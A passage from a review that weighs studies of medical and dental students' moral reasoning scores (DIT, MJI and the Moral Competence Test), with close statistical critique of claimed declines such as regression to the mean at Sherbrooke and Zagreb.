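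Other researchers compared students in different years, which is quicker than following one class to graduation. Fleisher, Kristjanson and colleagues (2003) gave the DIT-2 to first-year and fourth-year students and some residents (doctors in specialist training) at the University of Manitoba. They reported the study in a letter to the Canadian Medical Association Journal, *Pilot study of the Defining Issues Test*. Murrell (2014), in *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*, emailed all 593 medical students at the University of Tennessee and got 165 usable responses to the three-story short form. Akabayashi, Slingsby and colleagues (2004), in *The development of a brief and objective method for evaluating moral sensitivity*, mailed two DIT stories to students and recent graduates of a Japanese medical school.

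| Study | Earlier students | Average postconventional score | Later students | Average postconventional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleisher and colleagues, Manitoba | 75 in year 1 | 39.4 | 57 in year 4 | 40.8 |
| Murrell, Tennessee | 91 in years 1 and 2 | 41.5 | 74 in years 3 and 4 | 43.0 |
| Akabayashi and colleagues, Japan | 50 in year 1 | 49.3 | 51 in year 6 | 46.9 |

The Japanese scores come from only two stories, so their level can't be compared with the others. Within each school, though, earlier and later students scored about the same.

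Earlier and later students look alike partly because the comparisons are imprecise. In Tennessee, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 3.9 points in favour of the earlier students to 6.9 points in favour of the later ones. The later students were only about two years further on, so growth at the ordinary college rate would have put them about five points ahead, which is within the interval. The 30 students about to graduate averaged 45.1, against 41.5 for everybody else, a difference that could easily be chance or a real gain.

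The Tennessee comparison also can't separate the effect of later training from that of a course covering ethics and professionalism, which first- and second-year students had taken and third- and fourth-year students hadn't. If the course raised scores by a few points and later training did too, the two effects would cancel. Murrell reads the result as a failure of both the course and clinical training, but the data can't firmly support either conclusion.

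The student groups at Manitoba were three years apart, and growth at the college rate would have added about seven points over that time. If their scores were as spread out as American students' usually are, the 1.4-point difference almost rules out growth that fast. The residents scored about five points higher than the students, averaging 45.6 in their first year and 44.9 in their last, but there were only 33 residents, 6 of them in their final year. Fleisher and colleagues described the pattern as little difference between the groups, and planned to follow the first-year students through medical school.

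In the Japanese data, 54 per cent of first-year students thought Heinz should steal the drug for his dying wife, and 48 per cent thought a doctor should give a suffering patient a fatal dose. Among residents, only about 20 per cent and 26 per cent did. Oddly, postconventional scores barely differed between the years. Residents did give less weight than first-years to stage 3 reasons, about approval and relationships, and more to stage 4 reasons, about law and order, which counts as progress in Kohlberg's terms. So residents were much more cautious about what to do and somewhat more attached to rules, but gave principles about as much weight as first-years did. Even this is tentative, because only 27 per cent of residents responded.

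### Are medical graduates ahead of other people?

Moral reasoning scores can stay level during medical school and still be higher than other groups' scores. Jean-Tron, Ávila-Montiel and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in moral reasoning among medical graduates, graduates with other degrees*, gave the short DIT to three groups in Mexico City. The median P score was 33.3 among 88 doctors training in paediatrics, 26.6 among 82 graduates in other subjects and 20 among 67 adults without a degree.

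They call this the first evidence that studying medicine seems to influence moral reasoning. But the study compared the two groups at one point in time, after they had chosen, and been selected for, different paths. Medical schools select for academic ability, and Yingling and colleagues found that medical students in Illinois with better admission test scores also had slightly higher P scores on arrival (a correlation of .19). The trainee doctors may therefore have been ahead before they started medical school. Volunteering could also have skewed the comparison, because 29 per cent of the trainee doctors agreed to take part, against 88 per cent of the other graduates. If the more reflective doctors were more likely to agree, their group's average score would be too high.

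The difference is also smaller than it sounds. Three stories give each person 30 ranking points, so scores of 33.3 and 26.6 correspond to 10 and 8 points. Someone could make up those two points by ranking one postconventional item second instead of fourth in one story. The study is some evidence against the idea that doctors end up with weaker moral reasoning than comparable graduates, but it doesn't show how medical training affected their reasoning.

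### The fall at Sherbrooke

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from the University of Sherbrooke, where Johane Patenaude and colleagues invited all 92 new medical students to take a written version of the MJI, a 75-minute test with three dilemmas. The researchers invited the same students again at the end of their third year, and 54 completed the test both times. The students were then about 21 on average.

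The researchers calculated two scores from the same answers. A student's stage is the one that appears most often in the answers, with halfway values for ties. The weighted score reflects how often the student used each stage, with 100 points equal to one stage. Over the three years, the average stage was essentially unchanged, going from 3.46 to 3.48. The average weighted score fell from 348 to 330, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.028). The researchers emphasized the fall.

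An 18-point fall is less than a fifth of a stage. Kohlberg and his colleague Anne Colby, who wrote the scoring system, did not count a shift of half a stage or less in an individual's score as a change. Merril Pauls, who taught emergency medicine and bioethics at Dalhousie University, asked in a letter to the journal whether such a small difference meant anything. Pauls also asked when students should be expected to reach their highest stage, given that some start medical school with other degrees and a good deal of experience.

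A group average can show a real change that is too small to detect in any one person, so the half-stage rule isn't enough to dismiss the result. But the margin of error is wide. Based on the published figures, the true average fall could be anywhere from 2 to 34 points.

The researchers also described a "levelling" of moral reasoning, a claim that has had at least as much influence as their first. Students' scores mostly fell if they had been high at entry and rose if they had been low. Every student who had started at stage 4, or between 4 and 5, had a lower weighted score three years later. The researchers inferred that medical school had pulled everyone towards the same middling level. Pauls thought it odd that medical school should do most harm to the most morally mature students, and pointed out that the students who most needed to improve had improved.

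There is a simpler explanation for both halves of the pattern.

### What retesting does by itself

Any test score is partly luck. A student might have slept well, or happened to have thought about one of the dilemmas before. Many of the students who score highest on a given day were lucky as well as able, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next test, so their average goes down when they take it again. The lowest scorers tended to be unlucky, so their average goes up. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even when nobody's ability has changed.

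Regression to the mean is stronger when the first score is a weaker predictor of the second. On the DIT, the same people's scores on two occasions usually correlate at about .70 to .80. At Sherbrooke, the correlation between first-year and third-year results was −0.07 for weighted scores and −0.05 for stages. Both are practically zero, so a student's first-year result did not help predict their third-year result.

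One can work out from the published averages and spreads what to expect of a student with any given first score:

**Expected third-year score = 330 + r × (44.0 / 36.6) × (first-year score − 348)**

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, 330 and 348 are the average scores in the third and first years, and 44.0 and 36.6 are the standard deviations in those years. For a student who entered at 420, a little above stage 4, the formula predicts a third-year score of 330 − 0.07 × 1.2 × 72, or about 324. That is a drop of 96 points, nearly a whole stage.

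| First-year score | Expected third-year score with the actual correlation (−0.07) | Expected third-year score if the correlation had been 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 324 | 399 |
| 348 | 330 | 330 |
| 280 | 336 | 265 |

Of the 96 points, 18 come from the fall in the group's average, 72 from the loss of the student's original lead, and 6 from the slightly negative correlation. To avoid a decline, the student would have had to finish more than two standard deviations above the expected score, which would happen between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. It's therefore no surprise that all the high starters' scores fell. With a correlation of 0.8, the same student would have kept most of the lead.

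The students' scores had spread out by the third year. The standard deviation rose from 36.6 to 44.0 for the weighted score and from 0.45 to 0.57 for the stage. The students had changed rank, but medical school had not levelled them in any ordinary sense, because levelling that made their starting points irrelevant would have brought their scores closer together.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall in the group's average, because good and bad luck on the first test should cancel out across the group. If the fall wasn't chance, medical training may have caused it. Or students may have had less patience for a 75-minute writing exercise at the end of their third year than on registration day. Students earn credit on the MJI only for reasons they write down, so shorter answers could well lower their scores. Tired or hurried answers would also help explain why the first score predicted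 the second so badly.

### Did 45 of the 54 students decline?

The Sherbrooke researchers also report that weighted scores fell for 45 of the 54 students, but the rest of their figures don't fit that number. If five students in six had declined, it would be hard to put the result down to noise.

They sorted the students by change in stage. Seven students fell by more than half a stage, and their weighted scores dropped by 112 points on average. Eight rose by more than half a stage and gained 42 points on average. The other 39 moved by half a stage or not at all, and lost 14 points on average. The figure of 45 seems to come from counting everyone in the two groups whose average score fell, although those groups total 46 students.

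A group's average can fall while many of its members improve. Among the 39 students who stayed within half a stage, the changes had a standard deviation of 45 points, more than three times the average loss. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 24 of these students declined and 15 improved. Adding the seven who clearly fell, and perhaps one of the eight whose stage rose, gives about 32 decliners out of 54. With that average and spread, nearly all of the 39 could have declined only if something like three students had fallen by 160 points each while the others hardly moved, which is very unlikely given that all of them stayed within half a stage.

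Nineteen students went up by half a stage or more, 17 went down and 18 stayed where they were.

Even the evidence for an average loss among the 39 is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a p-value of 0.033, but a standard two-sided t-test on their published figures gives about 0.067, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They may have used a different test for this group. Murrell mentions that another critic, Jang, accused the Sherbrooke team in 2003 of misapplying statistical inference.

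Yavari (2016), in *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?*, nevertheless adds up the 7 and the 39, repeats the total of 45, and presents it as part of the evidence that ethical erosion is a universal problem. A more recent review, *Integrating the Teaching and Assessment of Moral Reasoning into Undergraduate Medical Education*, opens by stating as a fact that medical students' moral reasoning skills "have regressed".

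### High and low starters in Zagreb

Hren and colleagues in Zagreb ran the most ambitious study. Comparing students in different years at one time mixes the effects of training with differences between classes, while following one class mixes them with the effects of growing older and anything else that happens in the meantime. The researchers knew this, so they used both methods. In the autumn of 2004 they tested 707 students from all six years. They also compared three successive classes of second-years and retested some students from the two earlier classes. Their comparison group was the 298 young people who had never been to university.

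In the comparison of all six years, postconventional scores peaked in the third year and were lower afterwards. Because Zagreb students have one clinical course in their third year and only clinical courses from the fourth year on, the researchers suspected that contact with hospital life was lowering scores. But first- and second-year students also scored below the third-years, and year of study accounted for only about 2.6 per cent of the variation in scores. One unusually high-scoring class could produce much of that pattern.

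Retesting the same people is a better check, and here the averages did not fall.

| Students retested | Schema | First average | Second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 students, year 2 then year 4 | Postconventional (P) | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| | Maintaining norms | 30.7 | 31.2 |
| | Personal interest | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| 61 students, year 2 then year 3 | Postconventional (P) | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| | Maintaining norms | 29.8 | 31.7 |
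| | Personal interest | 26.6 | 23.0 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. If anything, they point slightly upwards, since the personal interest scores went down.

The regression in the study's title appears only when the researchers divide the students by the schema they first preferred. Students who first preferred postconventional items had lower P scores and higher maintaining norms scores on the second test, while those who first preferred another schema had higher P scores. Hren and colleagues interpret the first group's change as regression and the second group's as normal development. The same pattern appeared at Sherbrooke, and retesting alone would produce it here too. With a retest correlation of .75, a student who scored 50 when the average was 35 should score about 46 the next time, even if their moral reasoning had not changed.

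The researchers replied that if regression to the mean had played a large part, students who initially preferred norms or principles should have had higher personal interest scores on the retest, and they didn't.

The test is reasonable but not very sensitive, because personal interest scores fell by 2 to 4 points across the retested groups. A general fall of that size could cancel out a rise of a few points from regression to the mean, leaving no visible change. The other changes were all consistent with regression to the mean. High P scores fell, low ones rose, and students who had favoured personal interest favoured it less. The researchers concede that they can't exclude the effect. They could have measured it by testing the students twice within a few weeks at the start, sorting them by the first result, and measuring later change from the second.

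Timing is a more serious problem for their explanation. They claim to have demonstrated a "direct causative relationship" between clinical teaching and regression in moral reasoning. But the students retested in their third year, before the mainly clinical part of the course, showed the same pattern as those retested in their fourth. The fourth-years took their second test in the autumn, so they could have had only a few months of full clinical teaching. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that clinical teaching causes regression.

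The people outside university can't provide the comparisons needed to show that medical school caused the students' results. Their scores didn't rise with age, but the researchers tested them only once, so the scores can't show what happens to high scorers on a second test. They also can't show whether law or engineering students at the same university would have shown the same pattern of scores as the medical students.

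### Who took the second test, and how seriously?

Only some students take the test twice. At Sherbrooke, 59 per cent did. In Zagreb, where students identified themselves with a code they chose, the researchers could match 36 per cent of one class and about 31 per cent of the other. They blame organizational problems. The matched students look fairly typical at the outset, averaging 34.7 and 35.2 on their first test, against 35.2 and 33.7 for their whole classes, but the missing students may not have changed in the same way.

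The Sherbrooke researchers also thought their missing data was unrelated to moral reasoning. Most of the students they left out had handed in an incomplete questionnaire, and most were men. People who leave a long moral questionnaire unfinished may well differ from those who complete it twice, though it's hard to say in which direction that would bias the measured change in scores.

Effort is probably the bigger worry. New students are often eager to do what their school asks of them. Three years later, they gain nothing from filling in the same questionnaire and have exams to prepare for. Careless answers on the DIT pull scores towards the random baseline of about 29, lowering high scores and raising the lowest ones. The checks for inconsistent answers catch the worst cases but miss students who are merely less careful than before. Bored students could therefore produce scores much like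 those of students whose moral reasoning was levelling out.

A comparison group of non-medical students, retested at the same university over the same years, would deal with much of this, because they would get bored too. None of the DIT or MJI studies of medical students described here had one. Nadolny, Bruns and colleagues (2024), in *Moral competency of students at a german medical school*, followed German students over time, but they studied moral competence, which the P score does not measure. There appears to be no large recent study that retests medical students on the DIT, and no meta-analysis that pools the older ones.

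The case for a stall is reasonable. In Manitoba, Tennessee, Japan and Zagreb, students further into their training scored about the same as those near the start, and in Zagreb and Japan they were young enough that one would expect a clear rise. The Texas A&M students show that a stall isn't inevitable. The case for a fall rests mainly on an 18-point drop in one of two scores from 54 students in Quebec, and on subgroups in Zagreb that would have converged anyway. Medical school may still harm some students, but these studies give no good reason to think that the average student's score falls.

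## What could hold medical students' scores down?

If medical students' DIT scores stay level, something may be cancelling out the rise that other students show. Most explanations point to medical training, but to different parts of it, so they predict that scores will be held down at different times and on different kinds of question.

### Hierarchy and approval

The most commonly suspected cause is the hidden curriculum, the values and habits that students absorb from the way a hospital works rather than from lectures. For example, a student might attend a lecture on informed consent and then watch a surgeon hurry a patient through the consent form. Hafferty and Franks (1994), in *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, argued that doctors' identities form mostly through the hidden curriculum. They saw all of medical education as moral training,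 with ethics classes as a small part of it.

Students are also at the bottom of the hospital hierarchy, and the people above them write their evaluations. *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) surveyed students working on the wards. Those who had seen someone behave unethically had 37 per cent higher odds of having acted improperly themselves for fear of a poor evaluation, and 45 per cent higher odds of having done so to fit in with the team. Students who had acted improperly out of fear had more than twice the odds of saying that their ethical principles had eroded.

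The students reported all of this themselves. Those who feel guilty may remember other people's misconduct better, and students may feel that their principles have eroded without reasoning any worse about a dilemma.

Interviews give a better idea of what happens. For *Moral judgement development during medical student clinical training*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) interviewed 35 students in the three clinical years of an Australian medical school. Third-year students said they were confused, and some assumed that whatever a senior doctor told them to do must be right. One had been upset to hear a doctor tell a family that a patient would die, but a few months later, in the same situation, "felt nothing". Others said they knew they ought to speak up but wanted to survive medical school. The fifth-year students were more confident and talked about how they would treat their own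 juniors, though only six were interviewed.

Many of these students seem to have known what was wrong. *Deception, discrimination, and fear of reprisal* analysed ethics cases described by third-year students. Those who were afraid to speak up saw a trade-off between their academic survival and the patient's interests, which they couldn't have seen without recognising the moral problem. In terms of Rest's four components, their judgment was sound but their motivation or courage failed. The hidden curriculum could therefore considerably harm students' conduct without affecting their DIT scores.

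If dependence on seniors' approval affects the scores, it should lead students to give more weight to reasons about approval, which the DIT counts under personal interest. If anything, the Japanese and Zagreb results suggested the opposite. Deference might instead appear as respect for rules and office, as it may have among the Japanese residents, though respect for rules can also have a more flattering explanation.

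### Good reasons to care about rules

An emergency department treats the sickest patients first, and a doctor is being fair when they keep to that rule even if a likeable patient with a sprained wrist begs to be seen. Doctors also work under laws on consent, confidentiality and the end of life, many of which protect patients from doctors who trust their own judgment too much. A student who learns this may well give norms more weight than before, and if their P score dropped as a result, that would not necessarily be a moral loss.

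*Moral Distress in Ethical Dilemmas* (Constantin, Hoinoiu and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 senior students with 193 practising clinicians in Romania. About two-thirds of the clinicians, whom the researchers call physicians, were dentists, and most of the students were studying dentistry. Both groups rated items adapted from the DIT-2 about three stories: a dying patient who asks for an overdose, a husband who could steal a drug for his wife, and an escaped convict who has become a model citizen. The researchers compared ratings item by item and didn't calculate P scores.

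The physicians gave more weight to law, including the idea that laws must be respected or chaos will follow. The groups differed most on whether a person must pay for a crime even after becoming a good citizen. Ten of the 36 items differed significantly between the groups, when chance alone would produce about two.

This is weak evidence of adaptation to professional norms, because the differences came from the stories about theft and the fugitive, which have little to do with being a doctor. In the story about the dying patient, the two groups gave similar ratings to respect for the law and to professional codes. The only items there that separated them were about the patient's right to end her life and the personal meaning of death, and the physicians rated both higher. If medical work had taught these people to respect medical rules, one would expect the opposite pattern. The physicians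 had a median of 12 years' experience, so they were a good deal older than the students. Perhaps people in Romania get stricter about crime as they age, or the older generation was always stricter.

The best available comparison neither supports nor refutes the adaptation argument. The argument is also limited because a doctor who follows a protocol after thinking about why it is fair gets the same P score as one who follows it only because it is the protocol, if both rank the same items first.

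### How the Moral Competence Test works

The other explanations rest mostly on a different test, Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test (MCT), which was called the Moral Judgement Test until 2014. It has two stories. In the worker's dilemma, employees suspect that their firm is secretly recording them, and two of them break into an office and take tapes that prove it. In the doctor's dilemma, a woman dying of cancer asks for a fatal dose of morphine, and her doctor gives it to her.

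Respondents say whether they agree with what the character did. For each story, they then rate six arguments in favour and six against, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). Each side has one argument from each of Kohlberg's six stages. The test is meant to show whether people can recognise a good argument for the side they disagree with, and a bad one for their own. The result is the C-score:

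**C = 100 × (variation between stages) / (total variation)**

The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the person's average rating. The variation between stages is the same sum, but with each rating replaced by the person's average for arguments of that stage.

Suppose a shortened test has one dilemma about a doctor and three kinds of argument, which appeal to self-interest, law and principle. Anna, Ben and Clara all think the doctor was right.

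| Respondent | Arguments for the doctor (self-interest, law, principle) | Arguments against (same order) | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +3, +3, +3 | −3, −3, −3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0, +2, +4 | −4, −2, 0 | 40 |
| Clara | −2, +1, +4 | −4, −1, +2 | 86 |

Anna accepts any argument that supports her and rejects all others. Clara's ratings average zero, and their squares add up to 42, which is the total variation. Her averages for the three kinds of argument are −3, 0 and +3, and each covers two ratings, so the variation between stages is 36, or 86 per cent of the total. Real people are more like Anna than Clara. *Giving Moral Competence High Priority in Medical Education* (Nowak, Barciszewska and colleagues, 2021), which Lind co-wrote, reports that scores above 40 are rare. Lind counts 20 to 29.9 as sufficient for most dilemmas and 30 or more as high.

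If we swapped Clara's ratings for law and principle, she would like legal arguments best, whichever side they supported. Her C-score would still be 86, but the same preference would give her a low P score on the DIT.

A falling C-score and a flat P score are therefore different findings. The P score shows which considerations people put first, and the C-score shows how far they stick to the same standards when an argument goes against them. A student could become so opposed to euthanasia that they reject every argument for it, good or bad, while still ranking principles as highly as before. Their C-score would drop, but their P score wouldn't. Hegazi (2014), in *Shaping Medical Students' Empathy, Reflection and Moral Judgement*, reports that when Lind had liberals and conservatives answer as the other side would, they couldn't raise their C-scores the way people can raise their DIT scores.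 Yet Hegazi, like many writers on the subject, cites the DIT results from Zagreb and the interview results from Sherbrooke as agreeing with a fall in C-scores. These tests measure different things, so averaging their results together wouldn't be meaningful.

Random answers don't produce a C-score of zero, a weakness its users rarely mention. The six stage averages will always differ a bit by luck, and with 24 ratings the random baseline is 5/23, or about 22 out of 100. Anna, with her strong opinions, scores well below it. As on the DIT, careless answers pull scores towards the baseline, so a bored class that started at 30 could lose several points.

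### How far do C-scores fall?

Hegazi and Wilson (2013), in *Medical education and moral segmentation in medical students*, gave the test to 394 students at an Australian medical school in 2011 and to 486 in 2012. In both years, students further into the course had lower scores. Zielina, Škoda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring moral competence regression*, found the same pattern among 685 first- and fifth-year students at two Czech schools. Both teams compared different students at different stages of the course instead of following the same students through it. In Germany, Nadolny and colleagues gave the test to two groups twice, a year apart, and 288 students took it both times.

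| Study | Students compared | C-score | Worker's dilemma | Doctor's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegazi, Australia, 2011 | Year 1 and year 5 | 33.0 and 20.9 | 21.2 and 17.2 | 22.4 and 14.5 |
| Zielina and colleagues, Czech Republic, 2022–2023 | Year 1 and year 5 | 29.4 and 21.9 | Lower in year 5 | Lower in year 5 |
| Nadolny and colleagues, Germany, 2019–2020 | Semester 1, then semester 3 | 34.7, then 33.4 | 47.9, then 46.8 | 52.7, then 51.6 |
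| The same | Semester 5, then semester 7 | 29.8, then 27.8 | 44.6, then 42.8 | 45.3, then 44.1 |

The German falls are small enough to be due to chance, and Lind treats changes of under five points as no change. The second round also took place online during the pandemic. Still, a loss of one or two points a year would add up over four years to roughly the Czech difference of 7.5 points. The evidence for a fall is much stronger for C-scores than for P scores, because large samples from several countries show the same pattern. The main doubt is whether fifth-year students take the test as seriously as new students do.

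### The habit of looking for the right answer

Lind blamed the medical curriculum, which is demanding, tightly structured and focused mostly on facts, with little room for critical thinking. Students learn that questions have answers and that someone senior knows them. The Czech researchers similarly suspect that the teaching leaves little room for more than one defensible approach to a problem. People trained this way might decide what the doctor should have done and then mark every argument on the other side as wrong, as Anna does.

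If that's right, students on courses with more discussion should not show the same drop. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* (Zielina, Pinkasová and colleagues, 2025) compared 620 Czech medical students with 97 psychology students. The two groups scored almost the same in the first year. In the fifth, the psychology students were ahead by about 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized gap, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Lind's earlier German research also found that medical students' scores fell while those of students in other fields rose.

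This comparison is the best evidence that medical training itself helps hold scores down, because getting older or bored with questionnaires should affect psychology students too. But it included fewer than a hundred psychology students across both years, and the researchers had trouble finding suitable fifth-year classes to test. Psychology students may also have learned about Kohlberg's stages in lectures, which would make it easier to recognize the kind of reasoning each argument represents.

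The same researchers found that medical students who spent 15 minutes on the test scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who spent 5, while time made no difference among psychology students. Students in a hurry to reach the answer might well score lower, but so might students who rush for unrelated reasons, such as wanting to leave.

If cramming facts lowers scores, they should fall early in the degree, whereas the hidden curriculum should lower them only once students reach the wards. *The Teaching of Ethics and the Moral Competence of Medical and Nursing Students* (Martins, Santos and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study in which Lind followed German medical students over time. Scores dropped markedly between the first and fifth semesters, when German students are mostly learning basic science. They dropped less between the fifth and ninth, and partly recovered by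 the thirteenth. Nowak and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery in Poland, but had only nine students in the second and third years combined.

The Australian results are mixed on whether cramming or time on the wards holds scores down. Students there move into hospitals in their third year. In 2011, about half of the total difference had already appeared between the first and second years, which fits the cramming explanation. In 2012, second-year students had the highest average and the lower scores came later, which fits the ward explanation. One small result from Germany also points to the wards: students who had already worked in healthcare scored 3 points lower than those who hadn't. But they were also older, and older students tended to score lower anyway.

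### Reasoning worse only about medicine

Medical students may reason worse about medicine but as well as ever about most other things. Lind calls this moral segmentation and says it happens when people hand over responsibility for a judgment to an outside authority, such as a religion, an ideology, a military command or professional ethics. Hegazi and Wilson concluded that segmentation probably explained the decline in their students' scores, and that moral development itself had not been held back.

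Segmentation predicts that scores on the doctor's dilemma will fall while scores on the worker's dilemma hold steady. The Australian surveys don't clearly show this pattern. In 2011, scores differed significantly between years on the doctor's dilemma but not on the worker's (p = 0.23), which doesn't establish that the two dilemmas followed different patterns. When Hegazi tested the gap between them directly, it didn't vary significantly with year of study in either survey. Scores on the worker's dilemma probably fell too, since fifth-year students scored 4.0 points lower on it than first-year students, with a margin of error of about 3.5.

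The Czech study, which had more students in each of the two years, found significant falls in scores on both dilemmas. Scores fell more on the doctor's dilemma, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). In Germany, scores on the two dilemmas fell by about the same amount, and the doctor's dilemma was never the harder one.

Researchers also count individual students as segmented if their scores on the two dilemmas differ by at least 8 points. About half of the Australian students met this criterion, as did 75 to 78 per cent of the Germans. However, each dilemma's score is based on only 12 ratings, so it varies a lot by chance. By a rough calculation, about 78 per cent of people who answered at random would have a gap that large. The German gaps also went in both directions. In the first round, 41 per cent of students scored at least 8 points higher on the doctor's dilemma, and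 37 per cent scored at least 8 points higher on the worker's. The Australian percentage isn't comparable with the German ones, because Hegazi's scores for the separate dilemmas are only about half as large as the European scores, which suggests they were calculated differently.

In some countries, people do find the doctor's dilemma harder, but medical training may not be the reason. Martins and colleagues tested Portuguese students with an extra story about a judge who authorises torture to prevent a terrorist attack. Medical students averaged 46.1 on the worker's dilemma, 44.3 on the judge's and 33.4 on the doctor's. Nursing students had almost the same pattern (44.9, 43.0 and 34.4), and clinical experience is very unlikely to explain it, because they were in the first or second year of their course, with a median age of 19. Earlier studies in Brazil and Mexico had also found very low scores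 on the doctor's dilemma, which is why researchers wrote the judge's story. Scores may be low because the doctor's dilemma is about euthanasia, and many people have firm religious or legal convictions about that before they meet a patient.

Hegazi asked 24 third-year students why scores fell, and some of their answers sound more like adapting to hospital work than getting worse at moral reasoning. One said that "the longer you are in hospital, the more practical you become", especially about the law. The argument that lost the most support over the course was that the doctor was wrong because people should have complete faith in a doctor's devotion to preserving life. Lind's test places this argument at stage 5, so a student who stops accepting it will often lose points. But the students said they had been taught that a doctor's role is to relieve suffering, even if that sometimes shortens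 life. A student who rejects the argument for that reason may have thought about it harder than a first-year student who accepts it.

One student predicted that the results would be completely different in a country where euthanasia was legal. The German students, who on the whole approved of what the doctor did, scored slightly higher on the doctor's dilemma than on the worker's. But killing a patient on request is a crime in Germany too, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

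## What do dental students score, and can ethics teaching raise the scores?

Dental students are a useful comparison with medical students. Their courses are just as crowded with science and they also treat patients under supervision, but they rarely face life-and-death decisions. Researchers have tested fewer dental students, but one American dental school taught ethics throughout the degree and tested 23 classes at the start and end, which makes it possible to ask whether the teaching changed their scores.

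### Scores at different stages of training

Behar-Horenstein and Tolentino (2019), in *Exploring Dental Student Performance in Moral Reasoning*, invited all 332 first-semester students in four successive classes at one American school to take the DIT-2 during a compulsory ethics course, and 245 did. Meade, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning and Final-Year Undergraduate Dentistry Students in Australia*, surveyed the 66 students at the University of Adelaide who were within a month of finishing their degree, and 30 gave complete answers. During the same weeks, the team surveyed the 46 qualified dentists who were training as orthodontists at five Australian universities, for *A Cross-Sectional Study of Postgraduate Orthodontic Students' Moral Reasoning Ability* (Meade, Ju and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 37 replied, and 35 answered enough of the DIT-2 to get a score.

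The table also includes two older sets of results that the Adelaide paper cites.

| Students | Test | Average P score |
|---|---|---|
| First semester, one US school, 2015–2018 | DIT-2 | 34.3 to 38.0 |
| All years, one Brazilian school | DIT-1 | 36.3 to 40.3 |
| Dental students at another US university | DIT-1 | 42.3 to 52.9 |
| Final year, Adelaide, 2024 | DIT-2 | 37.8 |
| Trainee orthodontists, Australia, 2024 | DIT-2 | 31.1 |

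These studies tested different people, once each, so they can't show that dentists' scores hold steady through dental school and then fall when they specialise. The trainee orthodontists had a median age of 30, and nobody knows what they scored as undergraduates. The 6.7-point gap between the two Australian groups could also be partly chance, since with samples this small the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 14 points. American dental students at different universities differ from each other by more than the Australian groups do.

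Comparing separate groups can also make a decline in entering scores look like growth during school. At the University of Minnesota, Muriel Bebeau noticed that new dental students entered with lower DIT scores than earlier classes, even though their school and college grades were better. If each class starts lower than the one before, a survey of all the years will show students in later years ahead, even if no student's score has changed.

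Meade and colleagues compared the orthodontists' average with a threshold of 42, which they took from earlier work as the mark of high moral reasoning ability. The average is clearly below the threshold, by more than chance would explain. But the threshold has little support. In the Adelaide paper, Meade and colleagues mention a different figure, 50, and acknowledge that nobody has definitively established what average is acceptable. In the norms from Gungordu and colleagues, people of similar age and education to the Adelaide students averaged 36.1, so the Adelaide students were typical, and most groups like them would average below 42.

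The orthodontists' average is harder to explain away, because it is close to the 29 or so that random answers would produce. The researchers suggest it is low because orthodontics is partly a business, it seldom involves urgent decisions, and trainees have to follow protocols. But Australian undergraduates also work in clinics where patients usually pay part of the cost, and the Adelaide students scored higher. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the DIT-2 came at the end of the survey, after questions about professionalism and ten disciplinary cases.

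### The Minnesota ethics curriculum

Both Australian papers call for more ethics teaching, and the Adelaide students had received only four hours of it, all in their first year. *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (Bebeau, 2008) describes a 45-hour curriculum, spread over four years, for the Minnesota dental classes that graduated from 1985 to 2000. *The Status of Ethics Teaching and Learning in U.S. Dental Schools* (Lantz, Bebeau and Zarkowski, 2011) surveyed all 56 American dental schools then running a full programme. Separate ethics courses averaged 26.5 hours in the schools that had them, about half of one per cent of teaching time, so Minnesota's 45 hours would still have been under one per cent.

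The project began in the early 1980s and aimed to help students "identify, reason about, and adequately resolve" ethical problems in dentistry (Bebeau, *Teaching ethics in dentistry*, 1985). It follows Rest's four components, so it trains students to notice problems and act on them as well as judge them.

The course teaches what society and the profession expect of a dentist before it introduces dilemmas. Bebeau thinks that students who face dilemmas before they know what dentists owe their patients defend the values they arrived with. Students hear about admired dentists, meet others who have been in trouble with the licensing board, and write a mid-term exam essay setting out the profession's expectations. In some years, up to 30 per cent of the class complained about this approach in anonymous evaluations, some of them saying that the teacher was "imposing her values on us".

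In the third year, students listen to a recorded scene from a dental practice that contains a hidden ethical problem. When the recording stops, they reply aloud as the dentist. Markers check whether the student noticed the problem, not how good the solution is. Students also work through eight difficult cases, and for each one they plan what to do, practise the conversation with a classmate and write down what they would say. They then get written comments and can revise their answer for a better grade. Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, and attendance is compulsory.

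Students took the DIT when they arrived and again before they graduated. Bebeau reports how 1,207 of them changed, using the seven types that describe which schema a person prefers and how firmly.

| Type | On arrival | At graduation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (personal interest still prominent) | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 4 (firmly prefers maintaining norms) | 14% | 13.5% |
| 5 and 6 (between norms and principles) | 39% | 26% |
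| 7 (firmly prefers principles) | 42% | 59% |

The share of students who firmly preferred principles rose by 17 percentage points, or about 200 people, while the share who firmly preferred rules hardly changed. Most of that rise was matched by a fall in the number of students in between, so the course may have done more to settle undecided students than to convert those with a different outlook. Individual students may have moved between groups in other ways that cancelled out.

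Every student took the course, so there was no comparison group for estimating what would have happened without it. Bebeau and Thoma tried to compensate with a benchmark. They divided each class's average change by the spread of scores to get an effect size, and treated 0.35 or more (about 5 points on the P score) as a sign that teaching had caused the change. The 0.35 threshold came from *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985), a meta-analysis of 55 studies of ethics teaching and similar programmes.

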